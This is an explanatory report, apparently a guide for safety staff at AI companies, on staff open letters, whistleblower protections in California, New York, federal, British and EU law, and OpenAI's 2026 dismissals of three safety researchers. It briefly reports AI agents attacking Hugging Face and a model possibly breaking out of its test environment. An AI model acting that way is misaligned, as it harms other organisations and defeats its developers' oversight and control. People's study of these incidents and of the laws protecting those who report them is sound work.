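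The lawyer should check that the signatories really work at the company, set a date after which the offers lapse, and let people withdraw until then. The text should be worded carefully, since the length of the biology test is confidential and some of the people asked to sign may not have access to the test plan. For a threat to resign, colleagues could deposit resignation letters with instructions to deliver them if the launch goes ahead. This makes the threat much more credible, but they may be unemployed before they hear a good reason for the shorter test.

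### Three letters by AI staff

| | OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | The board resigns and reinstates Altman | AI companies adopt four principles protecting critics | The US government supports international work on ways to pace AI |
| Signatories | Over 700 of about 770 staff | 13 current and former staff, mostly from OpenAI | 1,134 at launch, later 1,386; about 4% of staff at the main companies on one count |
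| Anonymity | Named | Six of the 13 anonymous | Mostly named |
| Threat | Leaving for Microsoft | None | None |
| Response | The board negotiated | OpenAI defended its safety record | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Result | Altman back within days; most of the old board gone | Some related reforms, several of them earlier than the letter | Wide agreement in principle; effect on government unclear |

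OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal. The offer made the threat credible, and carrying it out would have left the company without most of its staff, so in the model both *q* and *L* were about as high as they can get.

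The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many signatories probably also felt loyal to him or feared for the company's work, and once 600 colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out. We can't tell from the letter how much each motive mattered.

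The 2023 letter shows that a nearly unanimous staff with other jobs waiting can defeat a board within days. It is much weaker evidence that staff could slow a launch, because signing helped employees protect their equity, whereas the evaluator would be asking colleagues to risk theirs. Staff also used their power to restore a chief executive after the board meant to supervise him had tried to remove him.

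The 2024 letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

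The signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). That was prudent, but it made the letter less forceful, because a company can't estimate what it would lose if it doesn't know who is unhappy. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but didn't address the letter's four principles.

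OpenAI opened its hotline in April and released most former staff from non-disparagement terms in May, so the June letter caused neither. Anthropic's later rule against using such clauses to silence safety concerns resembles the first principle, but it also followed the scandal over OpenAI's exit papers, which may have prompted it. The fourth principle would require a company to tolerate a breach of its own NDA, and the dismissals of October 2026 suggest that OpenAI is far from accepting that. The letter shows that a few insiders were worried enough to take a risk, but it provides little evidence of what such letters can achieve.

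### Pacing the Frontier

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is the hardest to interpret because leaders signed it too. It warns that automated AI research could make capabilities advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It says that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools". The letter had 1,134 signatures on launch day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

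thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the drafting. By asking for the ability to slow down later, the letter could attract people who oppose slowing down now, and it didn't require them to agree about how bad the danger is. The signatories did differ. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic in a crisis. The Decoder also reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it.

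Estimates of the share of staff who signed vary. A count reproduced by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, lists 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9 per cent). In October Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, guessed that 8 to 10 per cent of everyone at the leading developers had signed, according to thezvi. With 1,386 signatures, her guess implies a staff of about 14,000 to 17,000, while the LinkedIn figures add up to more than 26,000. She may have left out people who don't work on frontier models. Neither estimate measures support, because people who had doubts, never saw the letter or were waiting for a friend to sign count as non-signatories.

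The companies endorsed the letter quickly. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive, Amodei, had signed, and OpenAI said the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI progress. Agreeing required little of them, since neither had to delay anything. The letter therefore shows that leaders of these companies share the concern about pace, but not whether staff can make an employer do something it doesn't want to do.

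The letter had an audience inside the companies as well as in government. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed because it would help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the concern is widespread and knows that the others know it. In Granovetter's terms, an employee who has seen 1,000 colleagues sign a mild letter may need fewer colleagues to sign a stronger one before she does. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* may therefore be too gloomy in calling the letter a gesture that its signatories "must know is futile" because of the government's hostility to international collaboration.

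### The letter's effect and the effect of the incidents

The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman said on a podcast the day the letter launched that the world might need to pace AI development, and that he linked this to the attack. So a change in Altman's position after July could be due to the letter or the attack. The attack may also have led some people to sign, although the organizers had more than 1,100 names ready and so had probably started collecting them before the disclosure.

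One way to separate the letter's effect from other causes is to look at what had changed before it. Anthropic had published research in June that pointed to the need for pacing tools, so the letter didn't persuade Anthropic of that need. Another way is to compare what the letter asked for with what the companies then did. OpenAI paused parts of its training, which the letter had not requested. Each pause followed an incident involving OpenAI's own models, so the incidents explain the pauses much better than the letter does.

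By September even more was in the news. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, lists reports of Iranian and Houthi misuse of Anthropic's models and of another attack by OpenAI's agents, all within days of Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei's title still suggests that the letter influenced how people described the problem. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, credit Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense. A shared word can help rivals agree, though they may mean different things by it.

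### The campaign over Brockman's donation

OpenAI staff had a clearer success in 2026, on a political issue. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund (a "super PAC") that opposes AI regulation, and had committed another $25 million. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed the head of global affairs to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the company published a statement distancing itself from the fund. Seven serving employees also gave more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival fund, according to Fearn (2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

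Employees warned in internal messages that the donations were harming OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), an Arabic summary of Semafor's reporting. Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to make the second $25 million gift and called the matter a distraction (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

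This fits the model well. Nobody had to resign, because the company could see that it risked losing recruits, and conceding saved Brockman money. He gave up some political influence, and the phrase "no plans" leaves him free to change his mind.

Google staff have had less success against military contracts, which are worth money to the company. Fortune wrote in May 2026 that their leverage after a new Pentagon deal "appears limited". Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, had helped organize a demonstration and had taken sick leave and holiday to try to pressure the company. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she concluded petitions weren't enough and staff should have gone on strike. She may be right, but a strike by a few dozen people would have been a small loss to a company of Google's size.

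### Whether serving staff should say what they think

Some safety researchers privately think that all AI companies, including their own, should stop. People who want them to say so publicly argue that officials notice their silence. An official who hears a cheerful interview about alignment research may assume that the researchers have the risks under control. Officials may also find a warning that the race is reckless more telling from an employee of one of the companies than from a well-known outside scientist. If even a dozen respected employees at one company spoke publicly, it might become easier for their colleagues, and eventually their executives, to say the same.

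Other researchers think speaking out would achieve little. Prominent scientists have already given the warning, and many safety staff don't support a ban, so if everyone spoke frankly the public would hear another disagreement among experts. Speaking out can also reduce an employee's influence. The company may stop approving her interviews if she embarrasses it, and colleagues may become less willing to help her with the many small decisions she could otherwise improve. On this view, a good internal memo would do more to change the company's culture, with less risk to her influence.

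An employee can usually publish her general opinion of AI safely, but officials have heard similar opinions before. Her first-hand knowledge would be much more informative, but her NDA covers it. A researcher with real influence over launches should therefore be slower to give up that influence to make a general statement than a junior colleague whom nobody consults. If she does give interviews, she shouldn't sound more reassured than she is, and one plain sentence about her actual view would prevent most of the misunderstanding.

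Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* for objecting loudly, because companies fear that staff who see them as "the bad guys" will be harder to recruit and keep. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote in his published comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which is far stronger language than the letter's own. The letter's site carries 76 comments from signatories, so they could agree on a mild text without hiding stronger views. OpenAI states in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that staff may take part in politics in a personal capacity.

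Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI later dismissed him, Balesni and Wang. It denies that it did so because they spoke out, and says in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that it encourages "often spirited and highly critical" debate.

### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activity", which generally means employees acting together over pay or working conditions. Two people can be enough, and they don't need a recognized union. The company may not dismiss them for this, but most managers and supervisors aren't protected.

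The difficulty for safety staff is linking their concerns to working conditions. Astral Codex Ten suggests several subjects that have such a link, including whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and the prospect of AI automating researchers' own jobs. It concedes that employees probably couldn't argue that the end of the world would worsen their working conditions, because it would worsen everything else just as much.

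Two Supreme Court decisions help show when the law protects employees who speak out. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Court held that the law can protect employees who appeal to legislators about their interests as employees, so addressing a letter to the government doesn't by itself remove protection. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), it upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but didn't mention their labour dispute. An employee who publicly calls her company's model dangerous without mentioning her own work might also lack protection.

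By these standards, the 2024 letter probably had the strongest claim to protection, because it concerned retaliation and earned pay. *Pacing the Frontier* had a weaker claim, because it was mainly about public policy. The evaluator's letter would have a stronger claim if it asked for enough staff and time to do her job properly as well as for a safer launch, provided staffing and time are a real part of her complaint.

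Employees can strike over a public danger unrelated to their working conditions, but the company may be able to dismiss them for it. Even in a protected strike over pay or conditions, the company can hire permanent replacements, although strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up. According to Astral Codex Ten, this matters less for leading researchers, because a company could hardly replace dozens of them at once.

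The blog also describes a scenario in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to strike if their own company builds a model whose reasoning people can't read, on condition that the other group does the same. This would work like a conditional signature between companies, and it would give staff an answer to an executive who says the rival will build the model anyway. According to the blog, Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build one, and the arrangement might be only borderline legal, particularly if the two chief executives had quietly encouraged it.

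## Taking a concern to evaluators, regulators or the press

If 12 June is close and nobody has answered the evaluator's report, she may consider telling someone outside the company. Whom she tells affects what can be done about a one-week biology test and whether the law stops her employer from punishing her for it.

| Audience | What they can do | What protects her |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator working with the company | Question staff, examine tests, publish findings within agreed limits | The company's permission, and little else outside Britain |
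| Her own lawyer | Explain which laws apply and approach a regulator for her | Professional confidentiality |
| A whistleblower organization | Advise her and find her a lawyer | Confidentiality, if its lawyers take her on as a client |
| A regulator or attorney general | Demand documents, seek fines, sometimes restrict a model | Several statutes, each with conditions |
| A legislator | Hold hearings, summon executives, change the law | A few federal statutes |
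| A journalist | Publicize the problem within days | Almost nothing in America; British and EU law, under strict conditions |
| The public, through her own post | The same, without an editor to check her facts | The same as for a journalist |

Staff should see a lawyer before taking a concern to evaluators, regulators or the press. The guidance below depends on where they work, what their job is and what their company has published, and they could lose legal protection if they are wrong about any of these.

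### Evaluators as an audience for staff

Until 2026, outside evaluators dealt mostly with a company's models and seldom with its staff. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR carry out a limited inquiry, and METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. OpenAI also ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

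Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that autumn, giving METR's staff the "employee-like access" that Amodei had proposed. It also told employees they should share information with METR, except for certain categories. One is model architectures, the internal designs of its models, which Anthropic said had a high risk of leaking.

Telling staff to share makes disclosure the default, so an evaluator at Anthropic could probably tell METR that her test ran for one week instead of four, unless test plans fall into another excluded category. But staff still can't share architectures, one of the subjects that worry safety staff most. An employee who feared that a new design would hide a model's reasoning, as Mikita Balesni did at OpenAI, would have to describe the design to explain the fear. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting staff tell METR how much computation a model does before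 it writes anything, while keeping the rest of the design secret.

METR can ask executives awkward questions and publish what its agreement with the company allows, but it can't stop a launch. The questions and publication may be enough to influence the company if it wants METR's good opinion.

### What staff may say to an evaluator

These conversations depend on the company's permission, which may cover only one subject, person or means of communication. The limits can easily become unclear, as in the case of Greenblatt, who moved from Redwood to METR, first as a contractor and later as an employee. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt. Tomek Korbak, who was working with METR for OpenAI, says he talked to Greenblatt both on the company's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

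On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the design of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI investigated the leak, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the site. OpenAI later dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak says the company told him he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

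Permission to discuss a proposal with someone therefore may not cover discussing a test with that person, or discussing the proposal on a private phone. An employee may find it harder to tell whether a message arranging a meeting counts as contact through an unapproved channel, whether the evaluator may pass her concern to a regulator, or whether the company may ask the evaluator to identify her. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact between staff and auditors. He also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, so unclear rules may be making OpenAI staff less candid, which would make outside evaluation less useful.

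Until such rules exist, the evaluator should get written permission, communicate only through the company's systems and ask METR what it may do with anything she says. However, her managers may be able to read messages sent through those systems. A company that wanted frank conversations could give evaluators a channel that it promised not to monitor.

American statutes don't list private evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report. But under section 43C of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure her employer has authorized is treated as if she had reported to the employer. If a company formally invites its London staff to raise concerns with the evaluator METR, a worker who does so could have the same protection as one who writes to her manager.

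### California's SB 53

Most American safety staff work in California, where *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a danger or a breach of the Act, or use a contract to stop them from reporting.

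The Act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator qualifies because testing for biological weapons is her job, but a product engineer who sees the test plan probably doesn't. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The narrow definition is a weakness because a danger may be most obvious to someone whose job isn't safety. The engineer still has some protection under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that lets any employee report a violation of law to a government agency.

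A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either of two things. One is that the developer has violated the Act. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

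- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The danger doesn't count if the model only repeats information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, or if the danger comes from lawful federal government activity. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage.

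The permitted recipients are the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The evaluator should therefore write to the attorney general or use the attorney general's hotline.

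### The anonymous process and the remedies

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action they have taken. Officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for reports in which they are accused.

This partly makes up for OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for answering a safety concern. But an update needn't contain a decision, and the evaluator might not get her first one until weeks after 12 June. If she uses the company's channel, she should cite the Act so that the company can't treat her report as an ordinary concern that needs no update.

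If the company dismisses her and she sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof helps her a good deal, because the company has most of the documents.

She can also ask for a court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment will deter other covered employees from speaking up. If the order reinstated her, her equity could start vesting again, at about $83,000 a month. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

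In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls the Act a step forward because it protects internal reports, provides a secure channel and requires companies to tell staff about their rights. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized figures on employees' reports every year, which will give staff a first idea of whether anybody uses the law.

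### The shortened test under California law

Suppose the company has published a framework that promises a four-week biology test. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so the one-week test would violate the Act, and the evaluator could report it without showing that the model was dangerous. The wording of a framework therefore matters to staff. A company that wants to avoid liability has a reason to promise "appropriate testing" instead of a four-week test.

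If the framework sets no minimum, she may still have a violation to report when the company publishes the summary of its risk assessments and their results that is required at launch. The company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that implied a full test when the company had cut three weeks from it might break this rule. But she couldn't report that violation until the summary appeared, which might not be until launch day.

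Before then, and without a broken promise, she has to rely on the danger itself. Her strongest evidence is that the previous model gave its most worrying result in the third week of testing, and this model won't be tested that long. Under the assumptions in her memo, there is about an 11 per cent chance that a model with a clean one-week result could still help a novice. The Act sets no percentage at which a risk becomes "material", so a lawyer couldn't promise her that 11 per cent is enough. The company could also argue that a lack of safety evidence doesn't show the model is dangerous. Her report would be stronger if she described what the previous model did in week three and explained why this one is likely to do more.

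Even a successful report might not delay the launch. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but in the earlier example a three-week delay cost the company $30 million, so the fine alone would not make it wait. An inquiry from the attorney general might still worry executives and investors.

### New York and the RAISE Act

New York already gives her more protection if no rule has been broken. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers employees who tell a supervisor or a public body, but not a journalist, about an activity that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no 50-casualty threshold, and it covers former employees and many individual contractors. Before going to a public body, an employee should normally try to notify her employer, as the evaluator did with her memo.

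The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section of its own, but it gives developers new duties on safety plans and incident reports, and an employee who reports a breach of those duties can use section 740.

### Existing federal routes

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies, so an evaluator would have to bring her complaint under a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose.

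The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. As with a report to the SEC, a complaint about a rushed test could qualify only if the company had misled investors about its testing. OpenAI is still private, so an employee there would have to report to the SEC itself to be protected.

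The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against the government and receive a share of the money recovered. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) suggests that the Act could apply to companies that overstate their use of AI. By the same reasoning, a developer that won a federal contract by lying about its safety tests might be liable.

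Two less familiar laws protect people who work for federal contractors. Title 10, section 4701 of the US Code covers defence contractors, and title 41, section 4712 covers most others. Both protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" made to, for example, a member of Congress or an inspector general. These laws could matter a great deal to the evaluator because they don't require her to find a broken rule. The Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI and Google in May 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), but some of its agreements may not count as contracts under these laws. A court might also require a closer connection between the danger and the contract. She should get legal advice before relying on either law.

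### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give AI staff their own federal whistleblower law. Chuck Grassley introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who report an "AI violation", which includes breaking a federal law or failing "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The evaluator's complaint would fit the language about danger fairly well. She would say that the danger is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, and that a one-week test is not an appropriate response.

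The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced system. It covers contractors and former staff. Protected reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act, but not to the press.

Under the bill, anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. Someone who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. A company could not make anyone waive these rights in a contract or agree in advance to arbitrate. If a dismissal cost the evaluator 18 months of vesting, she would lose about $1.5 million of equity. A court that counted the equity as back pay would award her about $3 million, but the bill doesn't specify whether equity counts.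 The bill offers no rewards for reporting.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the gap. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw beforehand that the model might break out of its test environment and warned a government body. They prefer the bill's standard to the threshold of 50 casualties in California's law, SB 53. Their criticism is fair, but it applies to only half of the law, because SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the Act, however few people are in danger.

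Neither chamber has passed the bill yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, and it was still pending in early November, Legal 500 reports. Negotiations over the defence bill had not finished by 1 December, judging by *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If this Congress doesn't act before the next one meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill.

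The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, and its members have promised to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Taking a concern to legislators may therefore become more useful before it becomes better protected by law.

Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken state law. Introduced in the House in July 2026, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that one of the bill's authors is rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. Staff should watch whether any final version keeps SB 53's protection from retaliation, which a bill about safety plans could easily omit.

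### Britain

In Britain a protected disclosure can be about a likely danger to someone's health or safety, so a London evaluator doesn't have to identify a broken rule. She does have to show why danger is likely, but the evidence for that would have come from the missing three weeks.

The conditions for legal protection get stricter as an employee in Britain takes her concern further outside the company. Telling her employer, or telling her lawyer to get advice, requires only the reasonable belief that any protected disclosure needs. To report to a regulator, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within the subjects that Parliament has assigned to that regulator. Britain has no general AI regulator, so she might have to try the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with dangers to the public arising from work but probably doesn't expect reports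 from AI staff.

If she goes to a newspaper, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and telling the newspaper must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must normally have told her employer or a regulator first, unless she has good reason to fear that doing so would lead to punishment or the concealment of evidence. The law relaxes this last requirement for an "exceptionally serious" failure. A model likely to help novices make biological weapons might qualify, but a single uncertain test result might not. A tribunal can award unlimited compensation for dismissal. The law covers many agency workers and contractors as well as employees.

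### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. Staff can report to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, without telling their employer first.

The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who learned of the problem through work. They must be reporting a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one, but a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so an evaluator in Dublin could argue that a test too short to find the danger doesn't meet that duty. An evaluator in California would have to show more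 if the company hasn't promised a minimum test length.

The penalties are also large enough to affect a launch. The Commission can fine such a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, or 20 times the cost of the three-week delay.

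The directive sets stricter conditions for going to the press. It protects an employee who has already reported to an authority that took no suitable action within the time allowed, usually three months. It also protects her if she reasonably believes that the breach is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it. Member states' courts enforce these laws, so an evaluator in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but would probably have to rely on American law if her employer dismissed her.

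### The same test under each law

The table assumes that she works where each law applies and has told her manager already.

| Law | No rule broken | A rule broken | She is a contractor | She tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Perhaps, if the danger is specific and catastrophic | Yes, for a breach of the Act or of the company's published framework | No | No |
| New York's section 740 | Probably | Yes | Usually protected | No |
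| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | No | Only for fraud on investors or similar offences | Sometimes protected | No |
| Federal contractor laws | Possibly | Possibly, if the breach relates to a federal contract | Sometimes protected | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably | Yes, for a breach of federal law | Protected | No |
| British law | Probably, if she can show likely danger | Yes | Often protected | Only under the stricter conditions |
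| EU directive and AI Act | Only if the short test arguably fails the AI Act's duty to evaluate | Yes, for a breach of the AI Act | Protected | Only after an authority fails to act, or in an emergency |

AI companies often bring in outside specialists as contractors to test models for a few months. In California, such a tester might know exactly what an evaluator on staff knows but have no protection under SB 53, unless a court decided that the company was really her employer.

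### How often outside reports change anything

In 1995, the management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing as effective if it at least partly causes the organization to stop the wrongful practice within a reasonable time. They expected results to depend on how credible and powerful the whistleblower is, how much support she gets, how good her evidence is, and how much the organization relies on the practice. The last factor makes the evaluator less likely to succeed, because an AI developer relies on launching models quickly.

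Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus compared internal and external whistleblowers in a 1998 study of 33 people whose employers had fired them. The external whistleblowers tended to bring about more change, though their stronger evidence may explain much of that. They also suffered more extensive retaliation. The study leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem without firing them.

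Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a larger sample, 216 alleged financial frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 per cent of them, the media 13 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent, against 14 per cent in other industries. Insiders therefore play an important part in exposing fraud, and money seems to encourage them to come forward. But the study counted only frauds that became public, so it provides little evidence of how many warnings failed.

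Internal reports can also help. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports to the hotlines of about 1,000 American companies. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over three years. The hotlines may not be the cause, because better-run companies may encourage more reports.

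The AI cases fit Near and Miceli's point about reliance. After Vox published OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, the company abandoned them within a week. It could do so easily because it didn't need them to build or sell anything. The Information's story about Astra revealed something OpenAI did rely on. Its chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company looked for the leaker but did not withdraw the model.

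METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which it wrote with OpenAI's permission, may have had more influence than either story. Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, called it "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned days later. Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation beforehand, so outside pressure may have helped bring about the inquiry. But the attack was already public, and a single rushed test would attract far less attention.

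None of these studies covers disputes in which the company broke no rule. In such a dispute, the evaluator would be asking an attorney general to trust her judgement over her managers', and the attorney general may have few experts of his own in the field.

### The case for secrecy

AI developers' reasons for wanting NDAs also apply to sharing secrets with evaluators and officials, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each outsider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five outsiders and 39 per cent with 50. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. That is a legitimate aim, although people investigating why agents attacked another company need to see a lot of internal material.

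Carrying secrets outside approved systems also creates a security risk, because spies and criminals look for employees who do it. A safety researcher who keeps test results on her phone could expose them to theft, even if her motives are good. In September 2026, two senators proposed a law that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they prevent insider threats and the theft of models. Jim Banks, one of the sponsors, said adversaries were working to "exploit any weak link."

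An employee can also be wrong. The evaluator, for example, still doesn't know whether an outside laboratory has run a similar test. If she tells the attorney general and is mistaken, an official can ask the company for the result and close the case. If she tells a newspaper and is mistaken, her colleagues may face weeks of accusations before the company can publish enough to answer them, and people may take her next warning less seriously. She should therefore check her concern more carefully before taking it to a wider audience.

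These arguments are much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator, and a company that objects even to that is protecting more than its designs. Under SB 53, covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to other officials, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity and public safety.

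The evaluator can also leave out most of the company's secrets. The attorney general needs to know which model is involved, when the managers shortened the test, what the missing weeks would have covered and what the company has promised in public. He doesn't need the model's design or the prompts that got the previous model to help with a weapon. He can ask the company for those if he later thinks he needs them.

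## Dismissal after raising concerns

An employee who raises concerns only through lawful channels can still lose her job. Her company will almost certainly give some other reason for dismissing her, and sometimes that reason is true. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it is, as with OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026.

### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

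Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had circulated the proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and Wang had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. All three had publicly criticized the company or the industry.

Within weeks of The Information's story about Astra's design, OpenAI began looking for the leaker. According to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team wanted to see their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt and found that some of them had set the messages to disappear.

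About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason OpenAI gave him was "the way I communicated with METR", and that it gave no dates or details and put nothing in writing.

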